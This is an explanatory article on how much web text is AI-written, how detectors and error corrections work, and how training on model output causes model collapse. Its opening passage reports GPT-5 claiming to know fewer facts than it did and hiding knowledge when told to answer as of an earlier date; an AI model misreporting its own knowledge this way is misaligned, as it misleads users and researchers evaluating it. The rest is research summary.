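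GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and claimed to know less than it did. It answered 76% of the harder-to-guess facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. For the facts it said it didn't know, it still picked the right answer 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were an earlier date. GPT-5 then almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Researchers who want to test whether a model can forecast past events therefore can't rely on telling it to answer as if they hadn't happened yet.

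A model can misstate its own cutoff by years without having been swapped, as gpt-oss-120b does, but some users treat a wrong date as a sign that a company has secretly switched models. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024 in one interface and August 2025 in another. This is a single unconfirmed report, and both dates are earlier than the official cutoff of December 2025.

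## How much of the web is now written by AI?

About a quarter of web pages with a reasonable amount of text probably contain writing that a language model generated or edited. Among newly published pages, the share is between a third and a half. These are estimates because researchers have to rely on detectors, which are programs that predict from the text alone whether a model wrote it.

### Four measurements

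*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 23.6% of the pages in the latest snapshot, from August 2026, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, and 35% of the July pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

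Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled only new pages, those that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% of new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. They call these pages "websites", but they judged each one by the longest paragraph on a single page.

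The highest figure is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. It covers 55,400 English articles published since 2020. Of those from the first quarter of 2026, 49.9% were mostly AI-written.

| Source | Pages counted | What counts as AI-written | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 snapshot, at least 500 characters of main text | Generated or edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 23.6% |
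| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 snapshot | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram, raw flags | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Generated or substantially edited | Open Pangram, raw flags | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, new pages up to May 2025, a paragraph of at least 100 words | Generated or assisted | Pangram v3, raw flags | about 35% |
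| Graphite | English articles from January to March 2026, at least 100 words | Mostly AI | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, raw flags | 49.9% |

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from whether an estimate counts all pages or only new ones. Pew used the same snapshot and detector for both of its figures, but its figure for new pages (35%) is more than three times its figure for all pages (10%), because the snapshot is full of pages that people wrote before chatbots existed. The 35% is less certain, though, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical of new pages.

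The same distinction explains how one study can find a flat share and another a fast-rising one. Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Suppose 20 of every 100 pages are AI-written, and over a year 30 typical pages disappear and 30 new ones replace them, half of them AI-written. Six AI-written pages are lost and 15 are added, so the total rises from 20 to 29 even though the share among new pages hasn't changed.

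Graphite also counted only articles and list-style posts, which companies often publish in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. Its sample excludes shop pages and forum threads. The agency suspects that growth stalled because publishers noticed that AI-written articles do badly in search results.

Including edited text could change a study's estimate a lot, but the choice of detector may matter more. On a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%. A study that used Binoculars alone would mostly count fully generated text, even if it meant to include edited text.

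Language makes the comparison with Pew harder. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-written text in August 2026, against 17.0% of pages with no English. Pew's figure for English pages is 10%, though both studies used the same main detector on pages from the same archive, one month apart. Part of the difference arises because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and stripped the menus from the rest. They calculate that without these steps the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

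The detector's settings may account for some of the remaining gap. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT at Pew's setting, and 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 at the setting Visokay and colleagues used. A stricter setting like Pew's produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI-written pages, and Pew didn't correct for those misses. The higher estimate is more relevant to what a training corpus might contain, since curation pipelines also strip menus and tend to drop very short pages.

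### How detectors work and how to correct their errors

Binoculars relies on AI-written text being predictable to other language models. It divides a text's perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to a second model. A low result suggests that a model wrote the text. The method needs no examples of AI writing, but it can mistake famous text for AI output. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) studied websites that consist mostly of AI-written text. Its Binoculars-based system flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models predict it very well.

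Open Pangram is a small language model that its developer trained further on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. It gives each page a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researcher chooses the score above which a page is flagged.

Either kind of detector makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written page that the detector flags as AI-written. Researchers can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on old snapshots, where nearly every flag must be wrong. Open Pangram's rate was 4.5% on English-only pages but 28.5% on pages that mix English with another language. A false negative is an AI-written page that the detector misses. To measure these, researchers need text known to be AI-written. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI-generated texts in one English benchmark and 36% in a set covering other languages.

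If both error rates are known, correcting the total is simple. Suppose a snapshot has 1,000 pages, of which 200 are AI-written. A detector that catches 70% of AI-written pages flags 140 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 800 human-written pages, that adds 40, which makes 180 flags, or 18%. With p for the true share, f for the flagged share, s for the share of AI-written pages that the detector catches and e for its false-positive rate,

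f = sp + e(1 − p), and therefore p = (f − e) / (s − e).

In the example, (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) gives the true share, 0.20. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total, but people wrote 40 of the 180 flagged pages, which is a problem for anyone using a detector to filter training data.

The result depends on accurate error rates for the detector. If it catches only 50% of AI-written pages, the same 180 flags mean a true share of 29%. Measured error rates may be wrong for newer text because the benchmarks mostly contain output from older models. He and Govindan generated test sites with nine models from 2026, and their system missed every site made by five of those models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also missed all 67 sites that they made with the website builder Wix after its September 2026 update. A commercial version of Pangram caught all 67, but checking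 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Visokay and colleagues apply the correction with separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their 95% interval for August 2026 is narrow, 22.9–24.4%, but it assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, when chatbots arrived, and then stayed the same. When they assumed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the error rates drift from one snapshot to the next and got estimates between 9% and 22%. Drifting rates fitted the pilot data about as well as a single change did.

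Detectors may flag more text because more of it is AI-written or because false positives have increased, for instance if people have started to write more like chatbots. But the low end of the pilot's range is hard to reconcile with the results for new pages. Graphite's three commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles dated before ChatGPT, yet they classified about half of new articles as AI-written.

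### Where the AI-written pages are

AI-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for domains with many links from other well-linked domains. The share of AI-written pages was 11.6% in the top tier, which covers 0.001% of domains and includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The share was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which contains 90% of all domains, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The bottom two tiers together account for 79% of the increase in AI-written text since December 2021.

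The share also varies by type of domain, from 29.5% on .com to 14.6% on .org and about 6% on both .edu and .gov. Differences in language, page length and centrality explain only a small part of this variation. Pew's uncorrected figures are all lower but follow a similar pattern, with about 9% on .com and 1% on .edu and .gov in 2026.

Money is probably a major reason sites publish AI-written text. In their Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 80% of the mostly AI-written sites, compared with 60% of the others. In one case, 18 sites shared an advertising account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, all under the name of an invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

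An old web address doesn't guarantee human writing either. He and Govindan used Bing searches to find sites written mostly by AI, and two thirds of those sites had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some owners had switched to AI, and others had bought or revived abandoned addresses. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an empty placeholder in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries.

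### From pages to training tokens

None of these figures gives the share of AI-written tokens in a training corpus, partly because pages differ in length. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more are AI-written, compared with 16.7% of medium-length pages and 15.2% of those under 150 words. The long pages make up 54% of the total. If short, medium and long pages average 100, 225 and 1,000 words, and AI-written pages are as long as human-written ones in each group, then the 23.6% of pages estimated to be AI-written would contain about 28% of the words. The real gap between the page share and the word share could be smaller, because the estimates assume that detectors catch the same proportion of AI-written text at every length. A few very long human-written documents could also reverse the gap.

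The choice of snapshots probably matters more. A corpus drawn from every snapshot since 2013 consists largely of text from before ChatGPT, so its AI-written share would be far lower than that of the August 2026 snapshot alone. Adding books, code and other sources changes the share again. However, a developer who uses only recent English pages starts with an AI-written share of about 33% rather than 24%.

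Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI-written text. Hugging Face's filter for educational text, for example, removes 92% of FineWeb. If 24% of the tokens entering such a filter were AI-written and it kept them at twice the rate of human text, they would make up 39% of the output. If it kept them at half the rate, they would make up 14%. Nobody has published the real rates, but style affects the outcome. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting pages to look like Wikipedia reversed this filter's decision for about 7% of them and let in some text it would otherwise have rejected. Chatbots often write in a similarly tidy style, which could give their text an advantage.

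No published study appears to have measured the AI-written share of tokens in a finished training corpus. He and Govindan came closest, because they judged sites only on pages that had passed two typical curation steps. They applied the quality filter from Dolma, an open training dataset, and removed pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site. Together with checks on language and length, this left 20.7% of the pages. They then classified 117,069 sites, using 15 pages from each.

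He and Govindan found that 2.0% of sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022 were mostly AI-written. The share was 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for January to July 2026. They suspect the drop occurred because their detector misses text from newer models, so they treat the figures as lower bounds. The study counts sites rather than tokens and leaves out any site with fewer than 15 usable pages, but it shows that a lot of AI-written text gets through ordinary quality filters.

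Traces of AI-written text also appear in real training data. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "rich tapestry", in the snapshots behind FineWeb. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these phrases too, so the count can't be converted into a share of AI-written text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for the nonsense pages that some site owners generate to trap AI crawlers, and reports one among 443 million FineWeb documents. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page's garbled sentences as English with 98.5% confidence.

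## How can training on a model's output make the next model worse?

A language model's output is an imperfect copy of the text it learned from. It leaves out some rare things, makes common things slightly too common, and adds new mistakes. If the next model learns only from this copy, it cannot recover what is missing, and its own output will be an imperfect copy of that copy. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known account of what happens when this is repeated.

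Training on a model's output can cause what researchers call model collapse, which they divide into two stages. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning rare content such as unusual words, minor facts and uncommon opinions. Its answers to ordinary questions may be as good as before, so this stage is easy to overlook. In late collapse, the model loses most of its variety, and its output bears little resemblance to the original text.

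Model collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting because the knowledge is missing from the training text, so even a model that learned all of the text would lack it.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error. The main one arises because a corpus is finite. It contains only some of the things people could have written, and rare things are the most likely to be missing. This error would disappear if the corpus were infinitely large.

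The second is limited expressiveness, which means a model may be unable to represent the pattern in its data. Suppose the canal museum's visitors are mostly schoolchildren of about nine and pensioners of about seventy. A single bell curve fitted to their ages peaks near forty, though hardly anyone that age visits, and more data wouldn't help. On its own, though, this error causes damage only once, because the next bell curve can fit the output of the first one perfectly.

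The third error is imperfect training. A model may fail to learn a pattern it could represent, because the training method favours other solutions or rewards the wrong thing. An experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) probably combines this error with limited expressiveness. Le trained a small model, which wrote one character at a time, on 60,000 characters of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The model misspelled most of the rare words, so they were already missing from the first synthetic corpus. By the sixth generation, the corpus contained only 4% as many of the book's rarer words as it had at the start.

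These errors can partly cancel out or make each other worse. A more expressive model can represent the original text better, but it can also fit the random quirks of a small sample more closely and reproduce them in its output.

### A rare fact can disappear in one step

Suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions that the museum's lock flooded in 1953, and that a developer collects 1,000 texts at random. The chance that none of them mentions the flood is

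(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model trained only on those texts can't recover the fact, because nothing in them makes 1953 a better guess than 1954. It could still produce the sentence by luck, since a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence.

Even if the flood gets into the first sample, it can drop out of the next one. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training text exactly, and its successor trains on 1,000 new samples of its output. A fact that one text mentioned has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round, and a fact that two texts mentioned has a 14% chance. Including the cases where the first sample already missed it, the probability that the flood is gone is about 53% by the second sample and about 84% by the tenth. If there were 1,000 equally rare facts, about 370 would be missing from the first sample and about 840 from the tenth, and no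 later model could recover them.

The facts that survive become more common because they replace the ones that disappear. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the sample size stays fixed, all the texts eventually become the same. The chance that a given text is the one that remains equals its original frequency. The flood therefore has a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only thing the final model writes about.

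This ending can be a very long way off. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast such a process forgets a word. If a word appears λ times in the original corpus, the chance that it survives k generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ/k).

A word that appears 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. Training corpora contain trillions of tokens and mention most well-known facts far more than 100 times, so finite sampling alone mainly threatens words and facts that appear only a few times. But this calculation assumes that each model copies its training data nearly perfectly, and a real model may never mention a fact that it saw only a few times.

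Random sampling almost completely explains the loss of rare words in a simple enough model. Le trained a trigram model, which chooses each word by counting which words followed the previous two, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin, then trained each new model only on the last one's output. After twelve generations, four in five of the rare words had disappeared, and one passage of output read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Le compared the results with a calculation that ignored grammar and drew words at random from the previous corpus. Across two books and several mixtures of old and new text, the calculation predicted the share of rare words remaining to within 0.03 in every generation.

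### A bell curve gets narrower

A numerical example of late collapse starts with a Gaussian, the standard bell curve, which has a mean and a variance σ². We draw M numbers from it and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then discard the old numbers, draw M new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

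The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, because the sample determines it. The variance therefore comes out slightly too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M, and the next generation inherits the error. After n generations the expected variance is

σ² (1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

With M = 100, on average 99% of the variance remains after one generation and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after a hundred. (The rare-fact example also gave 37% because (1 − 1/N)ᴺ is close to 1/e for any large N.) The mean also drifts, and after a hundred generations it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started, so the final curve is both too narrow and in the wrong place.

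Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even when the bias is removed by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. This happens because the errors multiply. A variance that rises by 10% in one generation and falls by 10% in the next ends up at 99% of its starting value. The expected variance stays at σ² because a few chains of models with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With M = 100, the median chain retains about 36% of its variance after a hundred generations with the unbiased estimate, and about 13% with maximum likelihood.

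Larger samples slow this down but don't stop it. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, M, so a loss that takes a hundred generations with 100 samples would take about a million with a million samples. In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues calculated that the sample size would have to increase with every generation, and faster than linearly, to keep the expected error from growing without limit.

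### Generation settings can remove the tails much faster

Both examples assume that the synthetic text is a fair random sample of what the model could write. In practice it often isn't, because the software that runs a model can favour the more probable tokens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the most common setting for doing this, temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower values make likely tokens even more likely.

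Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%. Generating text at a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the second answer appears 1.2% of the time. If the next model learns that frequency perfectly and generates text at the same temperature, the share falls to 0.015%. This decline happens without any sampling error or fault in the models.

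Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found a similar effect with image generators, which they trained from scratch in every generation. When each new generator learned from a fair sample of the previous one's images, quality and variety declined. Generated faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger each time, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Settings that favoured better-looking images kept the quality up, but variety fell even faster. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, named after mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

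### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested their argument on text using OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned the finished model (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, had that model write another dataset, and continued to the ninth generation. They ran the experiment five times.

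They scored each model by its perplexity (lower is better) on real Wikipedia text kept out of training. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained on synthetic text alone, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, according to the paper, which would bring it to between 54 and 62. That is much worse than 34 but far better than 115, so the models were learning something useful from synthetic text.

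In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Perplexity then stayed at roughly 42 or below, which Shumailov and colleagues call minor degradation. The human text probably explains most of the difference between the two versions, but these models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, which may explain some of it.

The text also got stranger. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about church architecture. The ninth-generation model began with the word "architecture" and then listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that such repetition might be causing the damage, so they reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repetition was evidently not the whole cause.

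The researchers also used the first model to measure how probable the later models' text was. Later models produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, as expected from the theory, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Common patterns were crowding out rare ones, while each generation was also learning its predecessors' mistakes as if they were facts about language.

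The timing fits the simple theory less well, because sampling error should build up gradually. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) measured the paper's published curves and found that perplexity rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. The early jump probably happened because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so removes much of the rare material at once. The levelling off may have to do with OPT-125m's pretraining, which had already taught it far more than WikiText-2 contains.

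Le repeated the experiment in 2026 with fair random sampling and had the model write each passage without a prompt, so that no human text could enter that way. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, but with 10% fresh human text it levelled off at 68. The models trained only on synthetic text kept 59% of the rare words, more than the 33% that random sampling alone would have left. Le restarted each generation from the original pretrained weights and thinks those weights kept supplying words that had disappeared from the corpus.

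So the main finding holds without beam search, at least for this small model, but it is mostly evidence of early collapse. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov and colleagues reported only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models. They decided against training a language model from scratch in every generation because of the carbon emissions, and the later paper acknowledges that complete collapse may or may not occur within a few generations.

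### What disappears first

The simple theory predicts that the rarest content disappears first. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) tested this on grammar and style. Liu had GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, write 3,000 texts, trained it on them, and repeated this ten times. Structures that make prose flexible became less frequent, with question marks falling by 92%, passive verbs by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Features that people associate with chatbots became more frequent. Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%.

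Across 17 such features in five models, the number of nested grammatical relations a feature requires predicted how fast it declined better than its rarity did, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.23 for frequency. One exception was exclamation marks, which need no grammar but fell by 99%. Liu's settings also excluded the least likely tokens and penalised repetition, so some of these changes may come from the way the software generated text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations with two larger models of 7 billion parameters and found that rare variants disappeared before common ones. Rarity therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't determine the order by itself.

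In Liu's experiment, GPT-2's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13 because the text had become more uniform and so easier to predict. A developer could mistake that drop for an improvement and miss the problem. Perplexity on human-written text goes up instead, as it did in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

Social bias can grow too. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on professional biographies that it had written itself. They measured how much its ability to recognise people's occupations differed between men and women. In one version of the experiment, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens. After one round of training, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely fell, from 42.1% to 42.0%.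 After five rounds, the gap had reached 19.4 and the MMLU score had dropped to 32.1%.

The first round supports their claim that bias grows before other damage becomes visible. The later rounds are harder to interpret, because by then the model was getting worse at everything. In another version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5 as the MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing. Even so, early losses are likely to be uneven. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little written text online, argues that their languages, dialects and views are already in the tail. A model could lose much of its information about these communities and still write fluent English.

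### What the argument assumes

The theory assumes that the world stays the same and the only problem is incomplete copying. Le points out that in a changing world, even perfect copies go out of date. If 5% of facts change in each generation and no new human text arrives, a chain of models that copies without errors is still right on about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰) after ten generations. In experiments with 2,000 invented facts, Le found that models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. Something similar could happen with web text. If a model with a 2024 cutoff writes a page in 2026 without searching for newer information, the page's information is two years old, but a crawler dates the page 2026.

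The theory also assumes that everything a model writes goes into the next corpus. In practice, people discard some answers and correct others before publishing them online, and curation pipelines delete very repetitive text, which would probably include the list of jackrabbits. But selection can't restore a fact that no model wrote down, and a preference for polished text can reduce variety, as it did with the image generators. Developers who generate training text on purpose can select it far more carefully, for example by checking whether answers are correct.

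The most important assumption is replacement, which means that each generation's output takes the place of all earlier text. Shumailov and colleagues start from a general recipe,

next corpus = α × new model's output + β × previous corpus + γ × original text,

where the three shares add up to 1. Their proofs set β and γ to zero, so every model after the first learns only from its predecessor. (The paper originally said that α and γ were zero, which would have left out the new model's output altogether. The team fixed this in an *Author Correction* (2025).) The experiment that kept 10% of the original articles relaxed this assumption, and the damage was much smaller.

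Replacement poorly describes how developers build a corpus from the web. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots available when it releases a new one, and even the August 2026 snapshot probably consists mostly of pages that no model wrote or edited. The conditions of the proofs would hold only if a developer discarded all the older text and the new crawl contained only AI output.

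## Does the damage appear when human text stays in the mix?

Some damage can still appear, but much less than when each model trains only on the previous model's output. In accumulation experiments, researchers add each model's output to the older text and train the next model on all of it. The error then stays below a fixed limit instead of growing with every generation. It can still be higher than with human text alone, and some researchers call that increase model collapse too. Much of the dispute about whether collapse is a real danger comes from this difference in definition.

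### Why accumulation limits the error

Old web pages stay available when a new model comes out, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what difference this makes. They used linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The model predicts a number y from d inputs, x, by giving each input a weight:

y = w · x + noise.

For instance, the canal museum might predict its daily visitors from the temperature, the rainfall and the number of school trips. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. Because of the noise, which has variance σ², its estimate ŵ₁ is slightly wrong. For independent inputs with the same spread, the expected squared error is

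v = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

The model then produces T synthetic examples by applying ŵ₁ to the same inputs and adding fresh noise. Under replacement, the second model sees only these examples, so it inherits the first model's error and adds a new one, a₂. In general,

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ.

The new errors are independent and each has expected square v, so after n generations the total is nv.

Under accumulation, model n trains on n batches of equal size. Because the batches share the same inputs, its estimate is the average of the estimates that each batch would give by itself. The first n − 1 batches average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest batch alone would give ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ. The new estimate is therefore

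ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + aₙ/n.

The model still inherits its predecessor's error, but the new error shrinks by a factor of n. The expected squared error is

v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times v. After ten generations it is 1.55v, compared with 10v under replacement.

Part of this advantage comes from having more data, since the tenth model trains on ten times as many examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a replacement model that gets as many examples, all from its immediate predecessor. Its error after n generations is v(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or 2.9v after ten. That sum grows slowly but without limit, so keeping the old data helps in addition to having more data.

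Although accumulation limits the error in this regression, a developer would still do best to discard all the synthetic data. The first model, trained on a single real batch, had an error of v, which is lower than accumulation gives. Ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to v/10, about a fifteenth of what accumulation gives.

### The test on language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on language models with 9 million to 126 million parameters, using TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the researchers pretrained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The table gives some of the results as the average −log p on unseen stories from the original set, so lower is better.

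| Model and setting | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, generating at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| The same at temperature 1, with a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| A fifth of the stories, three passes over the data | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

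Replacing the earlier data at each generation made every model worse. The fourth GPT-2 model assigned the correct next token about 43% less probability, on a geometric average, than the first did, and the loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation. A low sampling temperature made the damage far worse, as expected, because it removes rare text. Giving the fourth replacement model as much data as the accumulation model reduced its loss only from 2.39 to 2.18.

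Accumulation improved every model, which the regression doesn't predict. The later models probably improved because they trained longer, since the fourth makes one pass over four times as much text. The synthetic stories did no visible harm, but they helped less than repeating the originals. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the originals reduced the loss from 2.56 to 1.99, while adding three synthetic sets reduced it only to 2.28.

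GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so those weren't human text either. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it. Stories for small children also contain few of the rare facts that a web corpus has to preserve. The team's test on images gives more reason for concern. When they trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error under accumulation rose slowly instead of staying flat. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

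A developer can't keep training on all the accumulated text forever, because the text would outgrow the budget. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive*, alongside replacement and accumulation. They kept all the text but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. If every generation adds an equal batch, only a tenth of the tenth model's sample is original text. The test error still appeared to level off, though there is no proof that it always does.

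### Can a small share of synthetic text stop progress?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They found that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, a larger dataset may eventually stop improving the model.

They also started from linear regression. A share p of the n training examples comes from a synthetic source whose weights differ from the true ones by δ. With plenty of data, the model settles on a weighted average of the two sources, w + pδ, so it is still wrong by pδ however many examples it sees. If c² is the average squared difference between the two sources' predictions, the error is approximately

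σ²d/n + p²c².

The first part shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays constant and sets a floor. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, and the first part stays above it until the dataset reaches a million examples. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contain AI-written text. With 24% synthetic data, the floor is 0.058, and the first part drops below it after about 1,700 examples.

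The 1% is therefore an example, not a threshold. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same result with a figure of 0.1%, and the formula gives a floor for any fixed share above zero. But the floor scales with the square of the share, so it is a hundred times lower at 0.1% than at 1%.

The result assumes that the share of synthetic data and its mismatch with real data both stay fixed as the dataset grows. "Synthetic" here means any training data that follows a different pattern from the test data, so outdated pages written by people would produce the same floor.

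The fixed mismatch is the more doubtful assumption. In an appendix, Dohmatob and colleagues calculate the mismatch for a source that is itself a regression model trained on real data. It is roughly σ²d/m, where m is the number of examples that model learned from. If m grows in step with n, the floor falls too, and the total error becomes

(1 + p²) σ²d/n.

At a share of 24%, the error is about 6% higher than with purely real data, whatever the size of the dataset, and it keeps falling as the dataset grows. AI-written web text probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, so that part of the mismatch should shrink. The part caused by a chatbot's habit of hedging, or by a temperature setting that favours common answers, may not shrink at all when the model learns from more text.

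The experiments give clearer evidence that synthetic data slows improvement than that it stops it. In simple networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, progress did level off as the synthetic share rose. For language, the team trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on short stories, had it write synthetic versions and mixed the two. As with TinyStories, a language model had written the "real" stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement from extra data, and the team expects a plateau at larger scales.

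Dohmatob and colleagues also looked for ways to avoid the floor. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers it, but only a weight close to zero removes it. Another method keeps a fixed share of real data and regenerates the rest with each improved model. This restored progress in their simulations, but when half the data was real, it did worse than training on the real half alone. Both methods require the developer to know which examples are synthetic, and that is difficult to determine for web text.

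### The two results agree, but the definitions don't

The regression results don't contradict each other, because the two groups define collapse differently. Under accumulation, the dataset grows without limit, yet the error settles at 1.64v and never falls, which Dohmatob and colleagues would call strong collapse. In the model Dohmatob and colleagues use, the error settles at a fixed number, p²c², so there is no collapse by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition.

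*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The table applies those definitions to the two regressions.

| What counts as collapse | Accumulation | Fixed share and mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | No | No |
| Error rises catastrophically | No | Only if the share and the mismatch are large |
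| Error is higher than with real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| Extra data no longer helps as it should | Yes | Yes |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Not measured | Not measured |
| Whole kinds of content vanish or blur together | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rare content disappears | Not measured | Not measured |
| Invented content appears | Not measured | Not measured |

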